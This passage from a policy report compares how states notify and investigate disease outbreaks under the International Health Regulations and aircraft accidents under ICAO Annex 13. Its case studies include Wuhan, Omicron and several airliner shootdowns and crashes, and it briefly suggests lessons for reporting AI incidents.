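Two governments can apply the Annex 2 test to the same facts and disagree. *Description of events reported to the Australian National Focal Point, 2014–2023* (Talwar and Kirk, 2026) cites a 2011 experiment in which focal points judged invented events. They did not always agree with one another, or with a panel of experts, on which events a state had to report. In *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, 76% of the respondents who had notified the WHO of a potential emergency said they based the decision mostly or completely on Annex 2. Of all respondents,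 13% had never notified the WHO of one. Only 5% said they had decided against notifying, for reasons ranging from a purely local outbreak to "maybe fear of its impact". Officials have little incentive to admit that fear in a survey, so the true share could well be higher.

### When the 24 hours begin

Article 6 gives a state 24 hours to notify the WHO after the state has assessed an event, but it does not limit how long the assessment may take. Under Annex 1, every state should be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, but this is a standard for building health systems, not a deadline for a particular outbreak.

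Russia, Malaysia, India, New Zealand and the United States proposed requiring states to assess an event within 48 hours of the national focal point receiving the information, according to a compilation of proposed amendments published by WHO (2023). The text that member states adopted in 2024 does not include this deadline. Even with it, a hospital or provincial government could have held back a report for weeks without the state missing a deadline, because the 48 hours would have started only when the information reached the focal point.

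After the first message, Article 6 requires the state to keep sending "timely, accurate and sufficiently detailed" information, such as laboratory results, numbers of cases and deaths, and the measures it has taken. As in the nuclear convention, the duty covers only information available to the state. Article 8 covers events that officials cannot yet classify, for example because they have too little information to answer the four questions. The state should then keep the WHO advised and consult it, so an unsure government can raise an event early without declaring a possible emergency.

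### Unofficial reports and the WHO's limits on publishing

Under Article 9, the WHO may take account of reports from any source, including newspapers, doctors, websites and other governments. It must assess them, tell the state where the event is reportedly happening, and try to verify them with that state before acting. Article 10 requires the state to send a first reply or acknowledgement, and the public health information it has, within 24 hours of the WHO's request. A government therefore cannot postpone the deadline by leaving its own assessment unfinished.

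*Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* explains that a state must also, as far as practicable, inform the WHO of a risk outside its own territory within 24 hours of receiving evidence of it in the form of imported or exported cases, carriers such as mosquitoes, or contaminated goods. The nuclear convention puts no comparable duty on a country that detects an accident in another country.

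In 2004, after SARS but before the new rules took effect, the WHO's regional office in Manila appointed one officer, paid for by Japan, to scan the media every day for rumours of outbreaks, according to *Regional event-based surveillance in WHO's Western Pacific Region*. But *Bringing together emerging and endemic zoonoses surveillance* warns that false reports can draw resources away from real outbreaks and bring unwarranted sanctions on countries that lack the laboratories to disprove them.

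What the WHO may do with a government's information is much more restricted. Where the IAEA forwards a first message to every party, the WHO generally has to keep a notification to itself, using it for verification, assessment and assistance, until one of the conditions in Article 11 applies:

- The Director-General has declared a "public health emergency of international concern", the formal alarm of the system.
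- The WHO has confirmed that the disease is spreading internationally.
- Evidence shows that control measures are unlikely to work, or that the state cannot carry them out.
- The movement of travellers or goods calls for immediate international control measures.

Before the WHO shares information about an outbreak with other governments, it must consult the state where the outbreak is occurring, and it shares the information in confidence. It may inform the public only if other information about the event is already public and people need an authoritative account. These limits encourage governments to report early, because they can do so without an immediate announcement to the world. They can also leave a neighbouring government unaware of an outbreak that the WHO has known about for days.

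A government can also refuse the WHO's offer to help investigate. Until 2025, Article 10 provided that the WHO "may" then share what it knows with other states. Under the amended article, it "should" do so when the size of the risk justifies it, taking the refusing government's views into account.

The Regulations set no penalty for a state that fails to report an outbreak. States first try to settle disputes by negotiation and can then, if both sides agree, refer them to the Director-General. Arbitration binds only states that have accepted it.

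### The 2024 amendments and the American withdrawal

In January 2022 the United States, dissatisfied with how the Regulations had worked during the pandemic, proposed a broad package of amendments. Other member states proposed more, bringing the total to over 300. The World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members vote, adopted a much smaller set by consensus on 1 June 2024. These amendments came into force for most parties on 19 September 2025.

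The amendments changed notification only slightly. Each state must now have a National IHR Authority to coordinate its work under the Regulations, alongside the focal point that handles messages. In Article 8, the provision that states "may" consult the WHO about unclear events now reads "should". The Director-General can now declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alarm. States rejected an "early action alert" for events short of an international emergency. The United States and the European Union had wanted a body to check compliance, but the amendments instead created a "facilitative and consultative" committee of states that meets at least once every two years.

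Eleven parties rejected the amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven did so because their parliaments had to approve the amendments first, and they expected to withdraw their rejections later. Political objections, chiefly about national sovereignty, seem to explain the decisions of Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States. The United States sent its rejection on 18 July 2025, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025). For Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia, the amendments were due to take effect later, in September 2026. States that reject the amendments remain bound by the earlier text, so two versions are now in force. This matters little for notification because both versions have the same four questions and 24-hour deadline.

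President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the WHO on his first day in office in January 2025, and his administration declared the withdrawal complete on 22 January 2026, after the required year's notice. The International Health Regulations allow countries outside the WHO to be parties, but do not plainly say what happens to a party that leaves the organisation. It is therefore open to argument whether the United States still has a legal duty to notify. American health agencies can still send information about outbreaks, and other countries can still ask for it, but the WHO has lost its largest funder and much of its everyday contact with American laboratories.

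### Wuhan, December 2019 to January 2020

A joint study by the WHO and China dated the earliest known patient's symptoms to 8 December 2019. On 27 December a hospital in Wuhan reported several cases of unexplained pneumonia to the district's disease control centre. The outbreak tested almost every part of the reporting procedure over the next two weeks.

| Date | Event | Days since first known symptoms |
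|---|---|---|
| 30 December | Wuhan's health commission sends urgent notices to hospitals, which leak online | 22 |
| 31 December | The commission announces 27 cases; the WHO learns of them | 23 |
| 1 January | The WHO asks China for verification | 24 |
| 3 January | China gives the WHO details of 44 cases | 26 |
| 11 January | A Shanghai laboratory's genome of the virus appears online | 34 |
| 12 January | China officially shares genome sequences with the WHO | 35 |
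| 20 January | China confirms that the virus passes between people | 43 |
| 30 January | The WHO declares an international emergency | 53 |

How the WHO learned of the outbreak was later disputed. Early WHO statements suggested that China had reported the cases on 31 December. In June 2020 the WHO published a more detailed chronology, which said that its office in China had found the announcement on the Wuhan commission's website and that its monitoring system had picked up a post on ProMED, a mailing list where doctors and scientists share reports of outbreaks. China first gave the WHO a direct account of the cases on 3 January, in reply to a request. Going by these dates, China took about two days to respond, unless it sent an earlier acknowledgement that was not published. Article 10 allows one day.

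The time from event to notice was 26 days, compared with 87 for SARS, or seven days if counted from the hospital's report on 27 December. That was fast by the standards of 2003 but slow under Annex 2, because Wuhan's own figures met its criteria for notification by 31 December at the latest.

China was slow to share what it knew about the new coronavirus. The Associated Press later found that several laboratories had evidence of the virus by the first days of January 2020, and that the Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced its genome by 2 January. The Chinese magazine Caixin reported that on 3 January the National Health Commission told laboratories not to publish findings about the virus without permission. China announced the coronavirus on 9 January. Two days later, Zhang Yongzhen, the head of a Shanghai laboratory, made the genome public by letting a colleague in Australia post it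 without official clearance. The authorities closed his laboratory for "rectification" the next day.

There is better evidence of what the Chinese government knew about the risk of spread between people. According to internal documents obtained by the Associated Press, the head of the National Health Commission told provincial officials in a confidential call on 14 January that the outbreak was the most severe challenge since SARS, and that the clusters suggested transmission between people. The public heard this six days later. In recordings of WHO meetings from the same weeks, officials complained that China was giving them information minutes before it appeared on state television, while the organisation publicly praised China's openness. The WHO had no power to demand more and needed China's cooperation to learn anything, which probably explains the praise. On the scale used here, China's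 messages were partial throughout.

China defended its conduct in a June 2020 white paper, *Fighting COVID-19: China in Action*. According to the paper, China began regularly updating the WHO and other countries, including the United States, on 3 January, its experts made a preliminary identification of the virus on 8 January, and its designated institutes submitted the genome on 12 January. The defence has some merit, because the first laboratories' evidence was preliminary, one of their reports had wrongly named SARS, and announcing the wrong virus also causes harm. Nobody published the SARS genome until April 2003, about five months after the first case. But a government can label an unconfirmed finding as provisional when sending it, so the need for confirmation does not justify withholding it for a week from the organisation whose job is to assess it.

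In May 2021 the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which the WHO set up at its members' request, credited doctors in Wuhan with spotting the unusual cases quickly. Its earlier progress report had found that Chinese authorities could have applied public health measures more forcefully in January 2020. The panel thought the WHO could have declared an emergency by 22 January, when its expert committee first met, eight days before it did so. It judged the procedures of the Regulations too slow for a fast-moving respiratory virus and found that most countries then wasted February waiting to see what would happen. It recommended that the WHO be able to publish information about outbreaks without a government's approval and send investigators at short notice. The 2024 amendments include neither power.

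### Omicron, November 2021

South Africa's report of a new COVID-19 variant is probably the best-known case of a government complying with the Regulations. Laboratories in Botswana and South Africa noticed unusual sequences of the virus in the third week of November 2021. South Africa reported the variant to the WHO on 24 November, and its health minister and scientists announced it at a press conference the next day. The earliest sample known at the time dated from 9 November, so the event-to-notice time was 15 days, almost all of it before anyone had recognised the variant. The WHO named it Omicron on 26 November. COVID-19 was already a declared emergency, so South Africa arguably had a duty to keep sending information and did not need to work through Annex 2 again.

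The United Kingdom announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries on the evening of the press conference. European Union members and the United States, which restricted travel from eight countries, followed within days. Dutch health authorities later found Omicron in samples taken in the Netherlands on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa had reported the variant. South Africa's foreign ministry called the bans "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing". Its scientists complained that the loss of flights was also delaying supplies to the laboratories that had found the variant.

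The Regulations did little to stop governments from imposing blanket travel bans against the WHO's advice. Article 43 allows a state to go further than the WHO recommends if it informs the WHO of the measures and its reasons within 48 hours. Under the 2024 amendments, the Director-General can only help the countries concerned talk to each other. Other governments saw that an early and candid report had led to travel bans, which could discourage them from reporting. Any regime that relies on states to report on themselves has to deal with this problem.

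### Measuring delays across hundreds of outbreaks

*Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection* (Chan, Brewer and colleagues, 2010) examined 281 outbreaks that the WHO verified between 1996 and 2009. Half were discovered within 23 days of starting, and half were made public within 32 days. Over the period, the time to discovery fell by about 7% a year and the time to public communication by about 6%. One of the investigators wrote in MDedge's *Widespread infection outbreaks pose biggest detection challenge* that the median time to discovery fell from 30 days in 1996 to 14 in 2008.

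*Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) extended the series to 347 outbreaks reported in Disease Outbreak News, the WHO's public bulletin. It excluded seasonal diseases, single cases and laboratory accidents. It used news archives and scientific papers to reconstruct the dates of each outbreak's first symptoms, discovery and first public report.

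| Median time from the start of the outbreak | Days |
|---|---|
| Discovery | 20 |
| First public communication | 32 |
| Laboratory confirmation | 36 |
| Report in the WHO's bulletin | 49 |

Discovery took a median of five days in the Western Pacific and 27 in Africa, and public communication took 19 days and 43 days. A comparison of countries by how democratic their governments were found no clear pattern. The least democratic quarter had the shortest time to discovery, at 10 days, but took about as long as the average to make outbreaks public. Those figures are consistent with governments learning of outbreaks early and disclosing them late, although slower public reporting has other possible causes. The *Internet and Free Press* analysis did find shorter delays in countries with a freer press and more internet use.

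Outbreaks were discovered faster after the Regulations came into force in June 2007. Kluberg and colleagues put the improvement at 84%. This figure comes from a hazard ratio of 1.84, which means that an undiscovered outbreak was 84% more likely to be discovered on a given day, not that delays fell by 84%. When they repeated the comparison with other dividing dates, the largest improvement fell in 2005, two years before the Regulations took effect. The time to public communication, which depends more on a government's willingness to speak, did not change significantly. SARS, the internet and better laboratories can explain most of the gain in discovery without the new rules.

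None of these figures measures the time between an event and a government's notification of the WHO. The WHO does not publish notification dates, so researchers substitute the date of the first public report or of the WHO's bulletin. The government may have notified the WHO before either date, or not at all. National records are no better. Talwar and Kirk reviewed 951 events reported to Australia's focal point between 2014 and 2023 and found that its database did not consistently show when an event began or make clear which events Australia had passed on to the WHO. Australia therefore cannot calculate its own delay, and because it has ample resources, few other countries are likely to be able to calculate theirs.

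The medians allow a rough estimate of how much the 24-hour rule can achieve. Suppose a state discovers an outbreak on day 20, assesses it in two days and notifies the WHO a day later, on day 23. It has met every standard in the Regulations, but the only binding deadline covers one of those 23 days. Most of the delay comes before any official has something to report, which is why the Regulations require states to build up surveillance as well as to notify the WHO.

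Speed also matters less in some outbreaks than in others. According to *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference*, a retrospective analysis of the 2009 influenza pandemic, faster testing of samples from California might have brought the global alert forward by about a week, to 18 April. By then the virus had spread throughout Mexico and the United States. The investigator writing for MDedge noted that nobody had yet proved that earlier detection improves the outcome.

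### How often the WHO hears from someone else first

*Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications* (Mondor, Brownstein and colleagues, 2012) found that, of the 266 outbreaks between 1996 and 2009 that could be dated, government sources were first to make 61% public and non-government sources 39%. The study could not reproduce the often-quoted figure that unofficial sources are the first to identify 65% of the outbreaks the WHO recognises. That figure comes from a 2001 article by David Heymann and Guénaël Rodier, then senior WHO officials, so it describes the years before SARS and the new Regulations.

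The two figures measure different things. A ministry can be the first to announce an outbreak to its own public while the WHO learns of it from a newspaper. In Wuhan, for example, an official body made the first public announcement, and the WHO found it online. The older figure is more relevant to designing a notification regime, but it is too old to be a good guide to the present. It seems safe to conclude that, in the years covered, between a third and two thirds of outbreaks came to light through someone other than the responsible government.

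Mondor and colleagues also found that outbreaks first reported by non-government sources became public after a median of 23 days, compared with 33 days for those first reported by governments. The difference was not statistically significant, and it nearly disappeared after they adjusted for region and for the change after SARS. Government reporting improved by about 6% a year over the period. The investigators thought competition from news sites and mailing lists possibly drove this improvement, but the study cannot show whether it did.

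States still use the official channels often. *Public health event communication under the International Health Regulations (2005)* covers the Western Pacific from September 2006 to January 2017. By the end of that period, all but one of the region's states had notified the WHO of at least one potential emergency. Most messages, however, were between countries, to trace the contacts of an infected traveller or follow up a patient who had gone home. This routine use keeps the offices in practice and gives officials in both countries a reason to answer.

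### The 7-1-7 target

In 2021 Thomas Frieden, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and colleagues proposed the 7-1-7 target for outbreaks. Under it, a country should detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify its own public health authorities within one day of detection, and complete a set of early response measures within seven more days. The WHO has since adopted the target in its general programme of work. Because the notification is domestic, 7-1-7 measures the steps before a government decides whether to inform anyone abroad.

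The first large trial covered 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda between 2018 and 2022, and 27% of them met all three 7-1-7 targets. According to *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, the countries chose serious events that reflected their main risks and had usable data, rather than a random sample, so the percentage does not describe outbreaks in general.

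Thailand later applied the 7-1-7 measure to every event it recorded. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,435 events from January 2024 to June 2025. Half met the full target, but none of those in hotels did. Thailand detected 85% of the events in time, notified 73% in time and responded to 83% in time. The median time from detection to notification was zero days. For the most dangerous diseases, which Thai law requires health workers to report within three hours, 95% of notifications were on time. The law does not explain all of this, since doctors are also more alert to plague than to food poisoning, but the short, specific deadline at least did not prevent prompt reporting.

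The Thai figures look much better than the trial's, partly because Thailand counted minor events as well as major ones. They also include only events that someone eventually noticed.

In South Sudan, which adopted the 7-1-7 target in August 2023, the main benefit so far has been better records. According to *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 target for timely outbreak detection*, only two of 25 earlier outbreaks, dating back to 2013, had complete dates for emergence, detection, notification and response, compared with seven of the nine after adoption.

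## How states report and investigate aircraft accidents

Aviation has the oldest of the three regimes. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention requires the country where a crash happens to send a brief notice to the other countries involved, then investigate and publish a report, within a year if possible. As far as outsiders can tell, governments send the notices reliably but investigate and publish reports much less reliably. *The Safety Paradox* (Searle, 2026), by the director of safety at the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, reports that between 2019 and 2023 governments completed only 63% of accident reports in line with Annex 13. When armed forces have brought down an airliner, the notice has still gone out, but the government responsible has usually denied or hidden the cause.

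### Who tells whom

Article 26 of the 1944 Chicago Convention, the founding treaty of international civil aviation, requires a country to open an inquiry when another member's aircraft has an accident on its territory that involves a death, a serious injury or a serious technical defect (ICAO, *Accident Investigation*). Annex 13 to the Convention sets out the procedure for these inquiries. The current text, ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), has applied since 28 November 2024. It contains both standards and recommendations. A state must follow the standards unless it tells ICAO that its own practice differs.

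Annex 13 leaves officials little room to argue about whether an event is an accident. It defines an accident as an event in which someone dies or is seriously injured because of an aircraft's operation, between the time the first passenger boards to fly and the time the last one leaves, or in which the aircraft goes missing or suffers major damage. Officials do not have to predict whether harm will cross a border, as they do under the nuclear convention. Annex 13 also covers serious incidents, in which an accident nearly happened, and lists examples in an attachment.

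The country where an accident happens must promptly notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based. It must also notify ICAO if the aircraft weighs more than 2,250 kilograms or has jet engines. When an Azerbaijan Airlines jet built in Brazil crashed in Kazakhstan in December 2024, for example, Kazakhstan had to notify Azerbaijan, Brazil and ICAO. If the country where a serious incident happened does not know about it, the country of registration or of the operator must send the notification instead, according to IATA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026).

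The notice identifies the aircraft, its operator and its route, and gives the time and place of the accident, the number of people on board, the number killed or seriously injured, and any dangerous goods on board. CARC, Jordan's civil aviation regulator, also lists the nature of the accident and the damage "so far as known", the terrain at the site, how much of the investigation the country will delegate, and the office sending the notice. A government must not delay the notice because some details are missing, and must send those details as soon as it can. The notice does not have to include the cause.

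Countries that receive a notice should acknowledge it. They must then send what they know about the aircraft and crew, and the operator's country must list any dangerous cargo. They also say whether they will send a representative and when that person will arrive. A government that reports a crash therefore gets technical help within hours or days, unlike one that reports an outbreak, which may face a travel ban.

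### Why other governments may join the investigation

In 1962, airlines around the world were flying jets that only a few countries could build. That year, ICAO's member states urged each other to notify the country of manufacture promptly of accidents, especially those involving large modern transport aircraft, and asked ICAO to study how that country could lend its experts. They did this because the country where a jet crashes may have nobody who knows its engines, and the country that built it needs to know whether a fault threatens every other aircraft of the same type.

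The countries where an aircraft is registered, designed and manufactured, and the country where its operator is based, each have the right to appoint an accredited representative to the investigation. *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, an explainer on ICAO's news site Uniting Aviation, lists these countries. Representatives may bring advisers, examine the wreckage, see the evidence, help read out the flight recorders, and join the discussions of findings and causes. Countries that lost citizens have a narrower right to send an expert, who may visit the site and receive the factual information that investigators release.

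Advisers often come from the manufacturer, so Boeing engineers help investigate crashes of Boeing aircraft. They have an obvious interest in the result, but they have the drawings, test equipment and maintenance data. Annex 13 manages this conflict of interest by giving control of the investigation to an investigator-in-charge appointed by the investigating country. It also requires the investigation authority to be independent of the aviation regulator and of anyone else who could interfere.

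Foreign representatives may not reveal the investigation's progress or findings without the investigating country's consent. This rule makes it easier for that country to admit them to the investigation, but it also gives the country control over what the public learns.

### A quick notice and a slow report

| Product | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Promptly, with no limit in hours | Countries of registration, operator, design and manufacture; ICAO for larger and jet aircraft |
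| Preliminary report, with established facts only | 30 days | The same countries and ICAO; the public too, if the accident attracts wide attention |
| Draft final report | 30 days for comments, extendable to 60 | Countries taking part |
| Final report | As soon as possible, and within 12 months if possible | The public |
| Interim statement, if there is no final report | Every anniversary of the accident | The public |

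Annex 13 separates the initial notice of an accident from the final report on its causes, so a government can report a crash without admitting anything about why it happened. The notice has to go out quickly to bring the right experts to the site while the evidence is fresh and to alert the country that certified the aircraft. Finding the causes may take months of laboratory work, and participating governments must have a chance to dispute the findings. If the investigators reject their comments, the final report should include those comments as an appendix. The same separation of warnings from lessons would suit AI incidents.

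Regulators can issue urgent safety warnings before investigators publish their reports. Nine days after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, the US aviation regulator ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with a faulty sensor. Indonesia published its final report almost a year after the crash. The US order was not enough, because it did not name the software that had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down, and a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. Regulators grounded the type within days of the second crash, long before the final report on either one.

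Annex 13 also covers governments that fail to act. If the country where the accident happened neither investigates nor delegates the investigation, another entitled country can ask in writing to take over, and should go ahead if it gets no reply within 30 days. If an investigating country publishes neither its final report nor an interim statement, a participating country can ask it for consent to publish a statement on the safety issues. Silence for 30 days counts as consent, but an explicit refusal blocks the statement.

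### No blame, and the cockpit recordings

Under Annex 13, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. Courts and prosecutors may do that in separate proceedings. The rule exists because pilots, mechanics and controllers are more likely to admit mistakes if investigators are not collecting evidence against them.

Annex 13 requires states to keep cockpit voice recordings, which capture the crew's working conversations and, in some accidents, their last words, from the public. Investigators may include parts of a transcript in the final report only when they are needed for the analysis. Annex 13 also protects witness statements, medical details and draft reports. A designated authority can release a protected record for another use, such as a trial, if it decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to the current and future investigations.

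This protection can be hard to reconcile with public trust. In 2026 India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) told the Supreme Court in an affidavit that Indian rules imposed an "absolute statutory prohibition" on giving the cockpit recordings from the Air India crash to any outside committee (The Pioneer, *Draft final probe report in Ahmedabad plane crash to be ready*, 2026). On that reading, India is stricter than Annex 13, which allows competing interests to be weighed. The secrecy is meant to protect safety, but it also prevents relatives who distrust the investigators from checking their work.

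DAC Beachcroft, a law firm, identifies parallel criminal or judicial proceedings as the most common reason for late or missing accident reports, since some countries treat a criminal case as overriding Annex 13 and suspend the safety investigation. Annex 13 keeps blame out of the safety report, but it cannot stop a state from giving the criminal case priority.

### Notices when the military was responsible

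On 8 January 2020 Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, a Boeing 737, took off from Tehran for Kyiv. About three minutes later an Iranian air defence unit hit it with the first of two missiles. All 176 people on board died. Hours earlier Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defences were expecting retaliation.

The Annex 13 channel worked even though Iran and the United States had had no diplomatic relations for forty years and had come close to war that week. Iran's investigators notified the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which represented the country of design and manufacture, and by the following day the NTSB had named an accredited representative.

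Iran at first gave a false account of the crash. Its officials blamed a technical fault, and its investigators' first bulletin, a day after the crash, described a fire and an attempt to turn back but did not mention a missile. On 9 January the Canadian and British prime ministers said that intelligence pointed to an Iranian missile, and a video of the strike was circulating. The head of Iran's civil aviation authority still ruled out a missile on 10 January. Early on 11 January, about three days after the crash, Iran's armed forces admitted that they had shot the aircraft down by mistake.

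The civil aviation chief may have believed what he said, but the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace commander later stated that he had told his superiors on the day of the crash that a missile had probably hit the aircraft. On the scale used here, the Iranian state's account was misleading, because the armed forces are part of the state and what they knew counts as the state's knowledge. Other airlines most needed the truth, because the airspace around Tehran had stayed open to civil flights while missile crews were on alert.

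Iran also ran the investigation, because the aircraft had crashed there. It kept the flight recorders for more than six months before French experts read them in Paris. In its final report, in March 2021, Iran attributed the shootdown to a missile unit that had failed to realign its radar after moving, mistook the airliner for a threat and fired without permission. Ukraine and Canada rejected the report, saying it did not adequately explain why this had happened.

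Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243 shows that the duty to notify other states of an accident can fall on a government other than the one that knows most about it. On 25 December 2024, Russian air defences responding to Ukrainian drones damaged the Embraer 190 as it approached Grozny, in southern Russia. The crew flew on across the Caspian Sea, and the aircraft crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board.

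Kazakhstan had the duty to notify and investigate. Russia had neither duty, because the aircraft did not crash there and Russia had not registered, operated, designed or built it. A state that damages an aircraft may therefore have no duty to notify anyone if the aircraft crashes in a neighbouring country. Annex 13 does require any state to give investigators relevant information when they ask. A state whose facilities or services the aircraft used, or would normally have used, before the accident must provide the information it has without waiting for a request. This second duty applied to Russia because the aircraft had been approaching a Russian airport.

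| Date | What the governments disclosed | Days since the crash |
|---|---|---|
| 25 December 2024 | Russia's aviation agency suggests a collision with birds | 0 |
| 28 December 2024 | President Putin apologises that the incident happened in Russian airspace; the Kremlin acknowledges that air defences were active | 3 |
| 4 February 2025 | Kazakhstan's preliminary report describes damage from outside objects, without saying whose | 41 |
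| 9 October 2025 | Putin says that two Russian missiles exploded about ten metres from the aircraft | 288 |

The bird-strike explanation lasted only a few days because survivors described explosions and photographs showed holes in the tail. President Aliyev of Azerbaijan publicly accused Russia of trying to cover up the cause. Azerbaijan also refused Russia's offer of an investigation by the Interstate Aviation Committee, a Moscow-based body serving several former Soviet states. Kazakhstan sent the flight recorders to Brazil. Kazakhstan's preliminary report came 11 days after the 30-day limit, but it established the physical facts eight months before Russia admitted firing.

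The three-day delay over flight 752 and the 288-day delay over flight 8243 measure how long each government took to publicly admit what its own forces had done, so they are not strictly event-to-notice times. Outside pressure came quickly in both cases and cannot explain the difference on its own. Iran had also lost many of its own citizens and had the wreckage on its territory, and domestic anger may have mattered as much as foreign intelligence.

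### Final reports

Searle's figure of 63% covers reports completed in line with Annex 13. *Global airline safety improves in 2025 despite rise in fatalities*, from Uganda's public broadcaster UBC, describes the same share as completed "on time". If that is what IATA measured, some of the other 37% appeared late, and fewer than 37% of accidents never get a final report. UBC also gives regional shares, from 19% in Africa to 81% in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet countries.

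Searle's own explanation is that accidents have become so rare that many states have lost the capacity to investigate them. The accident rate fell from one per 268,703 flights in 2005 to one per 760,000 in 2025. The regional figures fit this explanation fairly well. Several former Soviet states, whose governments few would expect to be the most open in the world, can call on the Interstate Aviation Committee's permanent staff. The comparison is rough because each region has few accidents.

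Two recent crashes had the same immediate cause, and the investigating governments treated the public very differently.

| | China Eastern 5735 | Air India 171 |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | 21 March 2022, 132 killed | 12 June 2025, 260 killed |
| Preliminary report | Completed in 30 days; China published only a summary | Published in 30 days |
| Interim statements | 2023 and 2024; none in 2025 or 2026 | 12 June 2026, without findings |
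| Final report | None known | Not published by 30 November 2026 |

China Eastern flight 5735, a Boeing 737 from Kunming to Guangzhou, dived into a hillside from cruising altitude. China's published summary did not explain why, and its 2024 statement reported no fault in the aircraft before take-off. In May 2025 the Civil Aviation Administration of China refused a citizen's request for a progress report, citing risks to "national security and social stability" (*Fuel Switches in the Cutoff Position on China Eastern flight 5735*, Fear of Landing, a blog about aviation accidents).

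The missing facts came from the NTSB, which had helped read out the recorders because the aircraft was American-made. The agency released its records on 29 April 2026, after a Chinese citizen requested them under the US Freedom of Information Act. According to ThePrint, they showed that the fuel switches of both engines had moved to cutoff together at 29,000 feet. Chen and Broderick report in *NTSB Documents Shed Light On China Eastern Crash* that the NTSB found no technical fault that would explain the crash. The data do not show who moved the switches. The voice recording might, but the NTSB gave the audio to China and kept no copy, according to View from the Wing's *Pilots Shut Off Both Engines Before China Eastern 737 Crash* (2026).

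That blog concludes that a pilot acted deliberately, which is plausible but unproven. It also interprets the release as a sign of American frustration with China. A simpler explanation is that US law requires the NTSB to open its records on a foreign investigation when the final report appears or two years after the accident, whichever is earlier. That law is in some tension with the confidentiality that Annex 13 requires of participants. Still, because another government had the right to take part, there was a second set of records that China did not control.

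Air India Flight 171, a Boeing 787 bound for London, crashed seconds after leaving Ahmedabad, killing 241 people on board and 19 on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) itself disclosed in its preliminary report that both fuel switches had moved to cutoff within a second of each other. It also reported that one pilot had asked the other why he had cut off the fuel and that the other had denied doing so, according to OrissaPOST's *Significant progress in AI171 crash probe*. The bureau did not identify the speakers or give the full exchange, which set off a public argument about whether a pilot or an electrical fault was responsible. Publishing a short extract from a protected recording can suggest who was to blame without giving the public enough evidence to judge.

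The final report has since been delayed repeatedly. Financial Express' *AI 171 crash anniversary* (2026) reported that the Supreme Court had told the AAIB in February 2026 to finish within three weeks, and that the aviation minister had promised the report "very soon" in March. Part of the delay came from engine tests that only US laboratories could do. On the first anniversary of the crash, the AAIB issued the interim statement that Annex 13 requires, and in July it told the court to expect a draft in October.

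On 18 November a government lawyer opposing a request for a separate inquiry said the investigation was nearly complete (Business Standard's *Investigation into deadly Air India crash in final stage, says govt*, 2026). On 30 November a pilots' federation asked the AAIB to examine a 2022 electrical fire on the same aircraft, without claiming that the fire caused the crash (Business Standard's *Ahmedabad plane crash*). The final report has no publication date (Eastern Eye's *Pilots' body says Air India crash jet suffered electrical failure in 2022*, 2026). It is not public whether the draft has gone to the United States for comment. If it went at the end of October, a full 60-day consultation would run to the end of December.

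### Visibility and self-interest

People often explain aviation's record by noting that nobody can hide a crashed airliner and that manufacturers and airlines profit from learning why it crashed. Both points are true, but they explain different parts of the record.

Governments send accident notices because airliner crashes are hard to hide. A missing airliner has a flight plan, a passenger list and relatives waiting at an airport, often in another country, so a government gains nothing by failing to report it. But this visibility does little to ensure that a final report follows. People around the world knew about China Eastern 5735 on the day it crashed, and a crash in Africa is no easier to hide than one in Kazakhstan.

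Manufacturers send engineers to investigations, and the airline trade association IATA presses governments for reports, out of self-interest. But the investigating state decides whether to publish. It may own the airline, as China owns China Eastern, or fear what its courts and public will do with the findings. Boeing would probably benefit from a Chinese report that cleared the 737, but it cannot require China to produce one.

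When a missile causes the crash, a state's self-interest discourages disclosure. An air defence unit holds the evidence, and its positions and procedures are secret. The manufacturer has no defect to fix, and the main lesson, that the state should have closed its airspace, embarrasses the government that has to publish it. An admission also invites claims for compensation. The rule against blame does little to reassure governments, because once investigators establish that a missile hit the aircraft, people will ask who fired it.

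States do not always deny military involvement. In July 1988 the United States acknowledged within a day that one of its warships had shot down Iran Air flight 655, although its first account of the airliner's course and height was wrong. After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, Ukraine delegated the investigation to the Netherlands, which had lost the most citizens. The Dutch identified the type of missile in their final report, 15 months after the crash, although Russia had admitted no involvement.

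ICAO is now encouraging that kind of delegation. In March 2026 its governing council approved an amendment to Annex 13 after crashes linked to suspected attacks or sabotage had raised doubts about whether investigations could proceed independently. ICAO said some states had ended such investigations or transferred them to other organisations, so reports came late or not at all. A state with a conflict of interest may hand over the investigation, invite ICAO or other states to observe, or publish verified facts early. The amendment also makes clear that investigators must have unrestricted access to evidence without delay. It takes effect on 23 November 2028, and the state with the conflict will still decide whether to delegate or invite observers.

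## Direct lines between rival governments, and the alternative of a central body

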